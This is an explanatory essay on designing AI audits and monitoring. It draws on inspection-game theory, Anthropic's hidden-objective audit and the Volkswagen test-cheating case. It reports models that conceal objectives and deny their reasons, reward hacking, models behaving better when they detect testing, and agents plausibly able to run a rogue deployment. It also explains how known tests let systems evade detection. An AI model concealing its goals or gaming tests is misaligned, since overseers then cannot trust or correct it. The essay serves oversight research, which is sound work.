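# Designing audits and monitoring that reveal hidden behaviour in AI systems

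## What an audit of an AI system has to reveal

In an audit of an AI system, people independent of the company that built it examine how the system behaves and whether the company's account of it is true. The word comes from accounting, where an outside firm checks a company's published figures against its private books and reports the result to investors. People in AI use the word much more loosely. It can mean a nonprofit spending a week questioning a new chatbot, researchers searching a model's training data for the source of an odd behaviour, software scanning the logs of a working AI agent, or a reviewer checking a company's safety report against its internal records. A good result from one of these checks is weak evidence of how the others would turn out.

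Concealment makes every part of an audit harder. Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may detect signs of testing and behave better while they are present. The company that owns the model also chooses which version outsiders see, for how long, and often what they may publish. An auditor who doesn't account for both problems can work carefully and still endorse a false claim about the system.

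### Terms

The *developer* is the company that trains and deploys the AI system, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. An *auditor* is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, that examines the developer or its AI system and reports what it finds. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, is an auditor in this broad sense. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that watches a system while it runs and flags suspect behaviour. For example, a second model might read every command a coding agent issues and alert an engineer when the agent tries to delete a log. *Hidden behaviour* is behaviour that a model shows in some conditions but does not show, or denies, under ordinary examination. For example, a coding model might follow security rules whenever a task looks like a test and skip them otherwise.

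Two terms for access come from software security. *Black-box access* is permission only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which anyone with a ChatGPT account has. *White-box access* also includes permission to inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input). An engineer who traces which activations change when a model gives a false answer is using white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a third category, *outside-the-box access*, which covers a model's training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

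The last two terms measure how good a method is. Suppose an auditor tries a method on 100 models, 10 of which are known to have a fault. If the method flags 8 of the 10, its *detection rate*, the share of real faults that it finds, is 80%. If it also flags 9 of the 90 faultless models, its *false alarm rate*, the share of faultless models that it flags, is 10%. In this example, 9 of the 17 alarms are false. That proportion rises when faults are rarer. Among 1,000 models with 10 faulty ones, the same method would raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Nobody knows in advance which real models have faults, so researchers measure detection rates on test models with a planted fault, a known hidden behaviour that they deliberately train into the model. Researchers call these test models "model organisms".

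### Two parties with something to hide

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives a simple example of a model concealing its objective. During training, a program called a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors outside the 47, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of getting a high score rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit why it did this. When someone asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it answered vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

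Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had come about, and three worked out its objective. The key step was finding the small set of training documents that described the scoring errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from the relative performance of four teams, and notes that a real fault may not trace back to such a clearly defined set of documents. Still, because the developer was cooperating, the case isolates the problem of a model that did not disclose its objective. Three teams overcame that problem with more material and better tools.

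The developer can also be the obstacle to an audit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. SecureBio got four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard for minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. None of this implies that Astra concealed anything or that OpenAI meant to, but a short testing window can leave behaviour undetected even when nobody intends it.

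Even an auditor with generous access may not be free to publish everything it finds. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer (METR, 2026). That is more access than most outsiders get. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. OpenAI could therefore have withheld findings, whether or not it did. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the post, so readers can at least take it into account.

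Concealment by a model and concealment by a developer require mostly different remedies. To uncover concealment by a model, an auditor needs training data, access to the model's internals, varied test conditions and some measurement of what the search tends to miss. To uncover concealment by a developer, the auditor needs guaranteed time, company records, interviews with staff, freedom to report, and penalties for false statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, compares the problem of concealment by developers to finance, where audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It concludes that an audit regime should either openly exclude some kinds of deception from its scope or commit to unusually deep access and effort.

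The two problems overlap in practice because an auditor can reach the model only through the developer. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may have no way to detect this. The team that failed in Anthropic's experiment suggests a similar dependence on the developer. It was denied the training data for legitimate experimental reasons, but a reluctant developer could withhold the same data to hinder an audit.

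### Four kinds of work under one name

Most outside work on AI systems is testing before release. Evaluators give a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does, sometimes to measure its abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and sometimes to look for bad conduct such as lying. The developer can then add safeguards or delay the release. The weakness of this testing is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so evaluators choose among them by rule of thumb. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make the results informative beyond the settings tested. He still sees some value in them, and said there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

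An alignment audit searches a model for hidden objectives, with the aim of explaining its behaviour rather than scoring it. In Anthropic's exercise, teams received a description of one odd behaviour, adding chocolate to recipes, and had to submit an explanation of its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. A release test would have recorded the chocolate if it happened to include a recipe request, but it would not have looked for the cause.

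Monitoring starts when the system is in use, to catch problems that the other two kinds of work miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI then paused access and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. A model that works on a problem for a long time has more chances to do something nobody wanted, and a test lasting a few minutes does not reproduce those conditions.

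Verifying a company's claims about its safety practices means examining the developer rather than the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. METR did some verification when it read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. There has been little such work so far, partly because, according to Brundage and colleagues, companies often describe the effectiveness of their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to check.

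The confusion matters in practice because laws and contracts now use the word "audit". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California's statutes of September 2026 define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That is close to verifying company practices. Unless some state law required the developer to look for hidden objectives, it could pass such an audit even if nobody had searched its model for them.

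### From pre-release tests to calls for full audits

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further themselves), and they never had the version that OpenAI deployed. Some people took METR for an auditor, but in May 2024 its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. She called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had done it under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would influence a release, and METR did not have the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

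Her reasons can be reversed to give a workable test of whether something deserves to be called an audit. The examiner must be able to see enough and be allowed to tell others what it finds, and something must depend on the findings.

Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that the known voluntary audits of leading private models relied mainly on black-box access. Government bodies then began to get somewhat more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. As of December 2025, though, most evaluators still had only the access an ordinary user has, and those with more access depended on the developer's goodwill.

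The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched publicly on 15 January 2026. Its founder, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI, which he left in October 2024 after seven years. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The institute is a think tank that develops auditing standards and argues for their adoption. It does not aim to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions plans for a few pilot audits with companies in *The Launch of AVERI*. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published alongside the launch, calls for independent examination of whole companies, with deep access to non-public information, and defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can support. It states that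 auditing in this sense "does not yet exist".

METR could see and say much more in 2026 than at the time of Barnes's clarification. In February and March of that year, it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public facts about how staff used them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

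After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". California's new laws regulate who may perform covered audits but do not require any developer to undergo one. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things assessors may see, depending on the evaluation. Such arrangements, including those that place evaluators inside a developer, still depend on the developer's consent.

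### The order of decisions

The designer of an audit first has to decide who or what the audit will examine and what question it should answer. Finding out whether a model has an objective its developer did not intend requires different people and evidence from finding out whether a company ran the tests it reported. The remaining decisions come in roughly the following order, although a single contract may well settle several at once.

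1. How often to inspect, and how to make the commitment believable to the developer.
2. What to announce. A developer needs some notice to arrange access, but one that knows the exact tests can tune the model to them.
3. What access to demand, both to the model and to the company's records and staff.
4. How to search the model with the access obtained. Anthropic's fourth team had fewer options here because of a decision made at the previous step.
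5. How to estimate what the search missed. A clean report from a method with an unknown detection rate is worth little.
6. What to do about a model that recognises the test.
7. What to monitor after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.
8. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays.
9. What the developer must disclose, and how much of the auditor's report the public gets to read. Developers can at present exert a good deal of influence over publication, so it is better to agree on this before the auditor has found anything.

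## Setting how often to inspect, and committing to it

An auditor can seldom check everything a developer does, so it must decide how often to look. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the mathematics of that decision to arms-control problems of the 1960s. In an inspection game, one player wants to verify that the other keeps to agreed rules but can make only partial checks, and the other may gain by breaking the rules and hiding it. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the first player when it inspects states that might divert nuclear material to weapons. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes such games from quality control, where faults occur at random and no adversary plans around the inspector. Checking whether a company skipped the safety tests it promised to run is an inspection game, unlike testing a chatbot for ordinary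 bugs, because the developer may have something to hide.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and skipping the tests would let it release a few weeks sooner. Call its gain from an undetected violation b. If the auditor catches it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty P, which could include lost customers as well as a fine. The auditor inspects with probability q, and an inspection finds an existing violation with probability d, the detection rate. A violator therefore gets caught with probability q × d, and its expected gain is

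b − q × d × (b + P).

A developer that complies gets zero. Violating doesn't pay when

q × d × (b + P) ≥ b.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) gives the usual meaning of deterrence in the field: inspections deter if the inspectee expects to gain less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour.

If b = $4 million, P = $16 million and d = 0.8, the condition becomes 16q ≥ 4, so the auditor has to inspect at least 25% of the time.

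For the auditor, an inspection costs c = 1, and finding a violation averts damage of L = 10. If the developer violates with probability v, an inspection saves v × d × L on average, which is 8v here. That exceeds the cost only if v is above 12.5%.

Suppose neither side can commit in advance. If the auditor always inspected, the developer would comply and the inspections would waste money. If the auditor never inspected, the developer would always violate, and inspecting would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the auditor to inspect 25% of the time and the developer to violate 12.5% of the time, which leaves both indifferent between their options. The auditor's expected loss is then 1.25 whether or not it inspects. If it doesn't inspect, it loses 12.5% of 10. If it does, it pays 1 and loses an average of 0.25 from violations it misses.

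If the auditor commits to inspecting just over 25% of the time, and the developer believes it, the developer does better by complying. Violations then stop, and the auditor's only loss, about 0.25, comes from the inspections themselves. That is four fifths less than it loses without commitment, though it inspects about as often.

The result goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, who let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance. Later writers call this inspector leadership. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, found the same pattern in a longer game, where the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over many periods. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment, but with commitment the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain. A developer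 that knows the auditor has used up its visits for the year can therefore break the rules until January without risking an inspection.

The simple game leaves out false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes them, and under suitable assumptions the inspectee still behaves legally in equilibrium once the inspector has announced its procedure. But false alarms raise the inspection frequency needed, because a developer that complies can still be penalised. Suppose an inspection wrongly condemns a compliant developer 10% of the time, and that developer incurs the same penalty of 16. The required frequency in the example rises from 25% to about 28%. With a false alarm rate of 50%, it would be 50%. Most false alarms would also hit honest developers, because inspectees choose legal behaviour in the vast majority of real cases,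 as the book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out.

### What higher penalties do

Without commitment, raising the fine, P, would not lower the 12.5% violation rate. That rate is set by the auditor's indifference, v = c / (d × L), which does not depend on P. If P rises from 16 to 36, the auditor needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time to keep the developer indifferent, half as often as before, and the developer still violates 12.5% of the time. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, credit this "paradox of penalties" to work that the political scientist George Tsebelis published around 1990.

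The paradox disappears if the auditor commits to an inspection rate. The higher penalty then lets the auditor promise fewer inspections and still get full compliance, at half the cost.

| Situation | Auditor inspects | Developer violates | Auditor's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No commitment, P = 16 | 25% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| No commitment, P = 36 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| Commitment, P = 16 | just over 25% | never | about 0.25 |
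| Commitment, P = 36 | just over 12.5% | never | about 0.125 |
| Detection rate of only 0.15, P = 16, with or without commitment | always | always | 9.5 |

Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. According to Agarwal and colleagues, they find that inspectors do inspect less when punishment is harsher, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. So a higher fine probably deters some offending even when the auditor can't commit to an inspection rate, though reduced inspection offsets part of the effect.

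The violation rate without commitment also depends on how much of the damage the auditor bears. The example assumes the auditor bears the whole loss of 10. An auditor that would lose only 2, perhaps through damage to its reputation, tolerates violations until v reaches 62.5%. If it stood to lose less than 1.25, it would never inspect, because a visit would not be worth the cost even if a violation were certain. This is one reason it matters who pays the auditor.

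The bottom row of the table shows what happens when the inspection method is weak. An auditor that inspects every time still catches a violator only with probability d. If d is below b / (b + P), which is 4/20 or 0.2 here, the developer gains by violating no matter how often the auditor inspects. With d = 0.15, the developer violates every time, and the auditor inspects every time because each inspection still averts slightly more damage than it costs. Deterring the developer would take a better inspection method or a higher penalty, about 23 in this case. This is a serious worry for AI audits because few methods have a measured detection rate, so nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold their method is on.

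Uncertainty about d is another reason to set the frequency above the estimated minimum needed for deterrence, with some margin. Suppose the auditor commits to 26% because it believes d is 0.8, but d is actually 0.7. Deterrence then requires nearly 29%, so the developer violates every time, and the auditor loses about 8.4 per period instead of 0.26. Committing to 30% would have prevented that for an extra 0.04 per period. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on them, because slightly too much inspection wastes only a little money, while slightly too little removes the whole deterrent effect.

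A period in this game is the time over which the developer collects its gain, which may be short for AI. Canty and colleagues study cases with a *critical time*, the longest an inspector can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to serve its purpose. A 25% chance of inspection each year is of little use against a violation that brings in all its profit in the first month after a release.

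### Making the promise believable

A promise to inspect is hard to believe because, if it works, the auditor has little reason to keep it. Once every developer complies, each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor would save money by skipping the next one. A developer that works this out will expect the auditor to skip it, and the promise will no longer deter. The same pressure arises in budget meetings when, after three years of clean reports, someone asks why the inspections are needed.

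Developers also can't easily tell whether an auditor is inspecting as often as it promised. An auditor that keeps its promise of a 25% chance of inspection each quarter will still go eight quarters without inspecting about 10% of the time, so a gap that long doesn't prove that the auditor has given up.

The most direct remedy is to set the inspection frequency by law, so that an auditor who skips an inspection breaks the law. Nuclear safeguards come close to this. Avenhaus and Okada note that various international safeguards systems already use the leadership principle, because the inspector notifies the inspected party of its procedure. However, a frequency set by law doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If developers adopt a new way of working that cuts the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.4, the auditor in the example needs to inspect 50% of the time, and a law that requires 25% no longer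 deters anyone. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a paper on law enforcement, makes the wider point that commitment has drawbacks as well as benefits. It considers offenders whose violation the enforcer can observe before choosing how to respond. For example, if a developer openly publishes no safety report, an auditor does better to react to that than to wait for a scheduled draw.

Public random draws let outsiders check the auditor. Before each quarter, the auditor publishes a rule that links a lottery result, or some other number it can't control, to the list of developers it will inspect. Afterwards, anyone can compare the draw with the inspections that took place and spot even one skipped visit at once. Without the draw, a pattern of skipping might take years to show. If advance notice would spoil the inspection, the auditor can hold the draw in private, with a trusted third party watching,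 and publish it later.

A prepaid budget can remove the auditor's temptation to skip inspections. If somebody has already paid for a year of inspections and the auditor can't recover or redirect the money, skipping a visit saves nothing. In the game, the inspection cost c is then zero when the auditor decides whether to inspect, so it has no reason to hold back even if it expects to find nothing. Yim's *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (2009) is about a committed budget of this kind. The arrangement depends on preventing the auditor from redirecting staff as well as money. Skilled staff are probably scarcer than money in AI auditing, and an auditor that can quietly move its best people to a paying client once again gains by skipping inspections.

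### Hiring a separate inspector

A regulator that can't bind itself may be able to hire an outside inspector with different incentives, paying a reward R for each proven violation and letting the inspector bear the cost of inspecting. The inspector keeps inspecting as long as v × d × R exceeds c. With R = 100 in the example, violations fall to 1.25%, and the regulator's expected loss is 0.35, made up of 0.1 in damage from uncaught violations and 0.25 in rewards. That is much closer to the 0.25 loss under full commitment than to the 1.25 loss under no commitment. Agarwal and colleagues cite several papers on this use of delegation, including Roland Strausz's *Delegation of monitoring in a principal-agent relationship* (1997). The regulator still has to be trusted to pay, but a court can enforce a debt more easily than a general intention to be vigilant.

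A developer can bribe a separate inspector. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and bureaucracies* (1986) is the classic treatment of such collusion between a supervisor and the party it supervises. In the example, a developer that gets caught is 20 worse off than one that doesn't, so it would pay the inspector up to 20 to keep quiet. A reward of 10 is too small to prevent that deal, but a reward of 100 is ample. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler recommended paying enforcers so well that collusion becomes irrational. A higher fine also raises the bribe a developer is willing to offer, so the inspector's reward has to rise with it. Instead of cash, the developer could offer a renewed contract or continued access to its models.

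Large rewards create problems of their own. An inspector who earns 100 for each proven violation has a motive to fake proof of violations that never happened, so somebody has to penalise false accusations. Agarwal and colleagues also mention work showing that rewards for inspectors can move violation rates in unexpected directions. The alternative is to pay for each inspection regardless of the result, but then the inspector may collect the fee without checking anything. David Rahman's *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2012) proposes keeping such an inspector honest by occasionally planting a violation and seeing whether the inspector reports it. For an AI auditor, this could mean hiding a false entry in a developer's test records, with the developer's cooperation.

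### Audits that depend on what the developer reports

So far the auditor has treated all developers alike. It can do better if developers first report something about themselves, because some reports are more tempting to fake than others. In Robert Townsend's 1979 work on *costly state verification*, one party must pay for a check to learn the truth about the other, and their contract specifies in advance which reports trigger a check. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) studied random audits whose probability depends on the report. An AI company might report that its new model is too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon. The auditor should concentrate on developers that make this claim, because a developer that admits its model is dangerous, and accepts expensive safeguards as a result, has little to gain by lying.

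Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the idea to many strategic agents at once. Their agents are people who apply for welfare benefits or loans, and the results carry over to AI developers only by analogy. Each agent has a true type and reports a type, and better reports earn larger payments. The principal commits to a probability of auditing each report and penalizes agents it catches lying. Das and colleagues assume that when several equilibria are possible, the agents settle on the one worst for the principal, whereas in most earlier work the question is whether truth-telling is *an* equilibrium.

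Their simplest example has equal numbers of low-type and high-type agents. An agent gets 1 for a low report and 2 for a high report, but loses 4 if the principal audits a false high report. If the probability of an audit is p, a low-type agent gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p by lying, so lying is no longer better once p reaches 25%. Just above 25%, everyone tells the truth and the principal's value is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, low-type agents are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie, which leaves the principal with 0.25. No policy is therefore strictly optimal, and the principal can only approach the best value by bringing p down towards 25%, as with the "just over 25%" in the inspection game.

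An audit body that hires only enough staff for a year of good behaviour may be able to sustain existing honesty but unable to stop a general slide into lying, so it needs about twice the capacity it expects to use. With 100 agents in the same example, 50 submit high reports if everyone is honest, and the principal needs about 13 audits to keep it that way. But if all 100 claim to be high, 13 audits cover only 13% of them, and agents gain by lying. Das and colleagues prove that with a budget of 25 audits or fewer, mass lying is an equilibrium whatever policy the principal adopts.

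Das and colleagues also confirm, in this richer setting, that higher penalties help a principal that can commit. If the penalty doubles, the principal can audit half as often, leave every agent's incentives unchanged and save money. They find that the optimal policy sometimes tolerates lies, because when nearly all agents are of the highest type, catching the rest costs more than it is worth. A regulator might accept that for small benefit claims, but it would be harder to defend if one false report could conceal a model that helps with weapons.

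Some of the theory's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that auditing a false report always exposes the lie, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect verification to future work. It also assumes so many agents that no single one affects the overall pattern of reports, but there are only a few leading AI developers.

### Training an AI solver and an AI auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton apply the inspection game to AI models. One model, the *solver*, may misbehave, and a second model audits it. The solver gains if it gets away with a persuasive wrong answer and loses if the auditor catches it. The auditor gives up some reward each time it checks. As before, at equilibrium a larger penalty for the solver lowers the frequency of checking, while the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that learning systems won't necessarily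 settle at this equilibrium, and they argue for changing the rewards during training.

The researchers tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. One copy, the solver, wrote Python code for a problem or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the code and either wrote one test that it expected the code to fail or stayed silent. The researchers ran the code against known tests to see which was right, and rewarded both. In one version, the reward table stayed fixed. In another, a program chose among eight reward tables after each of 80 rounds, favouring those that had recently led to good outcomes.

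Under a fixed reward table that looked plausible, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain this using the inspection game, arguing that the solver improved, so the auditor had too little reason to keep looking. Their numbers support this only loosely, because the solver still submitted wrong code in about 60% of samples at the end of the run, which left the auditor plenty to catch. The reward table suggests a more mundane explanation. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false accusation, but nothing for staying silent about wrong code. An auditor that was bad at writing tests would therefore learn to stay silent whether or not the solver improved. Under either explanation, the result shows that a fixed reward can unintentionally train an auditor to stay silent.

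Changing rewards did better, reducing the share of samples in which the solver submitted wrong code from 61.9% to 28.6%, while the three comparison runs ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to attempt those problems, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. On a separate set of programming problems, it again submitted less wrong code than the version trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck. Programming is also unusually easy to audit because the code can be run.

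The paper also proposes a way to keep an auditor flagging the faults it finds, which the experiment did not test. A more expensive judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. The sample is drawn only after the auditor has made its decision, and neither model can see the draw. The auditor can then be penalised for missing a fault. A small sample makes the estimate of how many faults got through noisy. If the judge reviews 5% of the passed answers, for example, each one represents 20 in that estimate. A regulator could use the same design on human auditors by re-inspecting a few randomly chosen developers they have cleared.

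### Where the theory fits a model poorly

Unlike a company, a model has no money to lose and no staff who read the law, and whether it responds to penalties at all depends on its training. When Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" to do something, they mean only that the training signal makes the behaviour more likely. They do not claim that the model reasons about rewards. A penalty in their experiment is an adjustment to the model's weights. The weights stop changing when training ends, so catching the model in a violation after that has no effect on it unless somebody trains it again.

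This makes the deterrence condition hard to apply. For a developer, b is roughly the profit from breaking a rule, which an outsider can at least guess. For a model, b is whatever tendency earlier training left behind, and nobody knows how to express that in the same units as a penalty. Anthropic, for example, trained a Claude model to exploit errors in its reward model. Telling that model that an auditor would inspect 25% of its answers might change its behaviour if training had taught it to act on such information, but it might equally keep exploiting the errors, for instance by adding chocolate to a sushi recipe. Training that penalises only the violations an auditor catches can also reinforce concealment along with good behaviour.

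Frequency is also less of a constraint with models. Sending a team into a company is expensive, but a program can read all or most of a model's answers at modest cost. When q is close to 1, catching violations depends almost entirely on d, the chance that an inspection detects a violation in the material it covers.

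## Deciding what to announce and what to keep secret

The detection rate depends partly on what the developer knows before an inspection. Announcing how often the auditor inspects can deter the developer, as in the inspection game, without helping it pass. Announcing what the tests contain does help it pass, because it can tune its model to those items alone. In the earlier example, the detection rate d might then fall from 0.8 to 0.15, and no inspection frequency would deter the developer. Publishing detailed results lets the public judge the developer, but also reveals which faults the auditor detects well.

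The party with something to hide here is the developer, rather than a model that recognises tests.

### Volkswagen and the known test cycle

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies cars using published driving cycles, run on rollers in a laboratory. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits. According to the Justice Department, they realised that they couldn't meet the nitrogen oxide limit and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to use software to cheat on the standard tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice as saying that the software's inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles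 were involved and that emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this, not the EPA. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported criticism that the EPA's procedures were predictable and outdated. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at the university fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. On the official cycle in the state regulator's laboratory, the same two cars were below the limit.

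The difference between the laboratory and road results was hard to explain away. The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes, and they began the road tests with warm engines, when emissions should be lower. Difficult roads could explain only part of the excess, because the third car met the limit on the same routes except in the hills, where its emissions were about ten times the limit. The choice of route also mattered, since one of the Volkswagens met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, and a short test there might have cleared it.

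A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the agency's compliance director told all manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard cycles, under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). He did not describe the tests. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," said his colleague Chris Grundler (quoted in Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). The agency would also borrow cars from private owners and use rental cars, so that it no longer depended on vehicles that manufacturers supplied (Autoblog, 2015, *EPA message to automakers*).

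California's air regulator, CARB, also warned manufacturers that it would immediately start testing for such software. By November, it had found evidence of the software in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels too (CARB, 2015). The warning probably did little to hinder the investigation, because the cars were already on the road. But an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers could change the model overnight. An auditor that plans to give notice should therefore first secure a copy of the model, or at least a reliable way to identify the version.

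### Announcing the number of tests

The case for disclosure is strongest for the amount of testing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of *machine unlearning*, which removes the influence of particular people's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy laws in the EU and China require companies to delete data on request, but thorough unlearning makes a model less accurate, so developers have a reason to do it incompletely.

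In their model, the developer chooses ε, a measure of how much trace the deleted data may leave. At zero nothing remains, and the loss of accuracy grows as ε shrinks. The auditor runs m statistical tests at a cost of c each and imposes a fine p if any of them fails. If the tests are independent and raise no false alarms, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − e^(−mε).

A developer that fails must also redo the deletion to a required standard. The auditor's payoff is its expected income from fines, minus the cost of testing and an amount for incomplete deletion. That amount depends on how much the auditor values deletion relative to money.

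With undisclosed auditing, the two sides choose at the same time. The developer can't see the number of tests, m, so the auditor can't use it to influence ε and just maximises fines minus costs, which takes ln(pε/c)/ε tests if pε is greater than c. Lin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which this number of tests and the developer's ε are best replies to each other. With disclosed auditing, the auditor announces m before the developer chooses ε, so the auditor can plan for the developer's response.

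The table shows the results of their formulas for a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and a required ε of 0.1 or less, when the developer must delete 2% of its data. These values are close to those in the paper's simulation. Fractional numbers of tests are averages.

| Auditing policy | Tests | ε | Chance of a fine | Fines minus costs | Developer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undisclosed | 6.2 | 0.084 | 40% | 1.9 | −17.0 |
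| Disclosed, equal weight on money and deletion | 2.7 | 0.119 | 27% | 2.8 | −12.5 |
| Disclosed, 100 times the weight on deletion | 7.0 | 0.080 | 43% | 1.6 | −17.7 |

With equal weights, the auditor and the developer both gain from disclosure, but the people who asked for deletion lose. By promising to limit its testing, the auditor keeps ε high enough to detect with a few cheap tests. This benefits the auditor but is an odd aim for a regulator. It also leaves ε above the required limit of 0.1, whereas secret auditing kept it below.

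An auditor that cares mainly about deletion uses the announcement as a threat. It promises more tests than it would run in secret, which improves deletion slightly and leaves the developer worse off. Lin and colleagues prove that disclosure raises the auditor's total payoff whatever the weights, and that it leads to fewer tests and weaker deletion whenever the auditor's weight on money is above a threshold. They show a gain for the developer only in simulations, which use a small classifier of handwritten digits and equal weights. In these, disclosure raised the developer's payoff by up to 41% and the auditor's by up to 563%. I wouldn't read much into the second figure, because the auditor's payoff is gains minus costs, and percentage changes become very large when the starting payoff is close to zero.

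The model also assumes that the auditor keeps its promise and values income from fines, which many auditors never receive. The developer learns only the number of tests, not which records the auditor will probe, so the result doesn't support publishing the tests themselves.

### Publishing results by category

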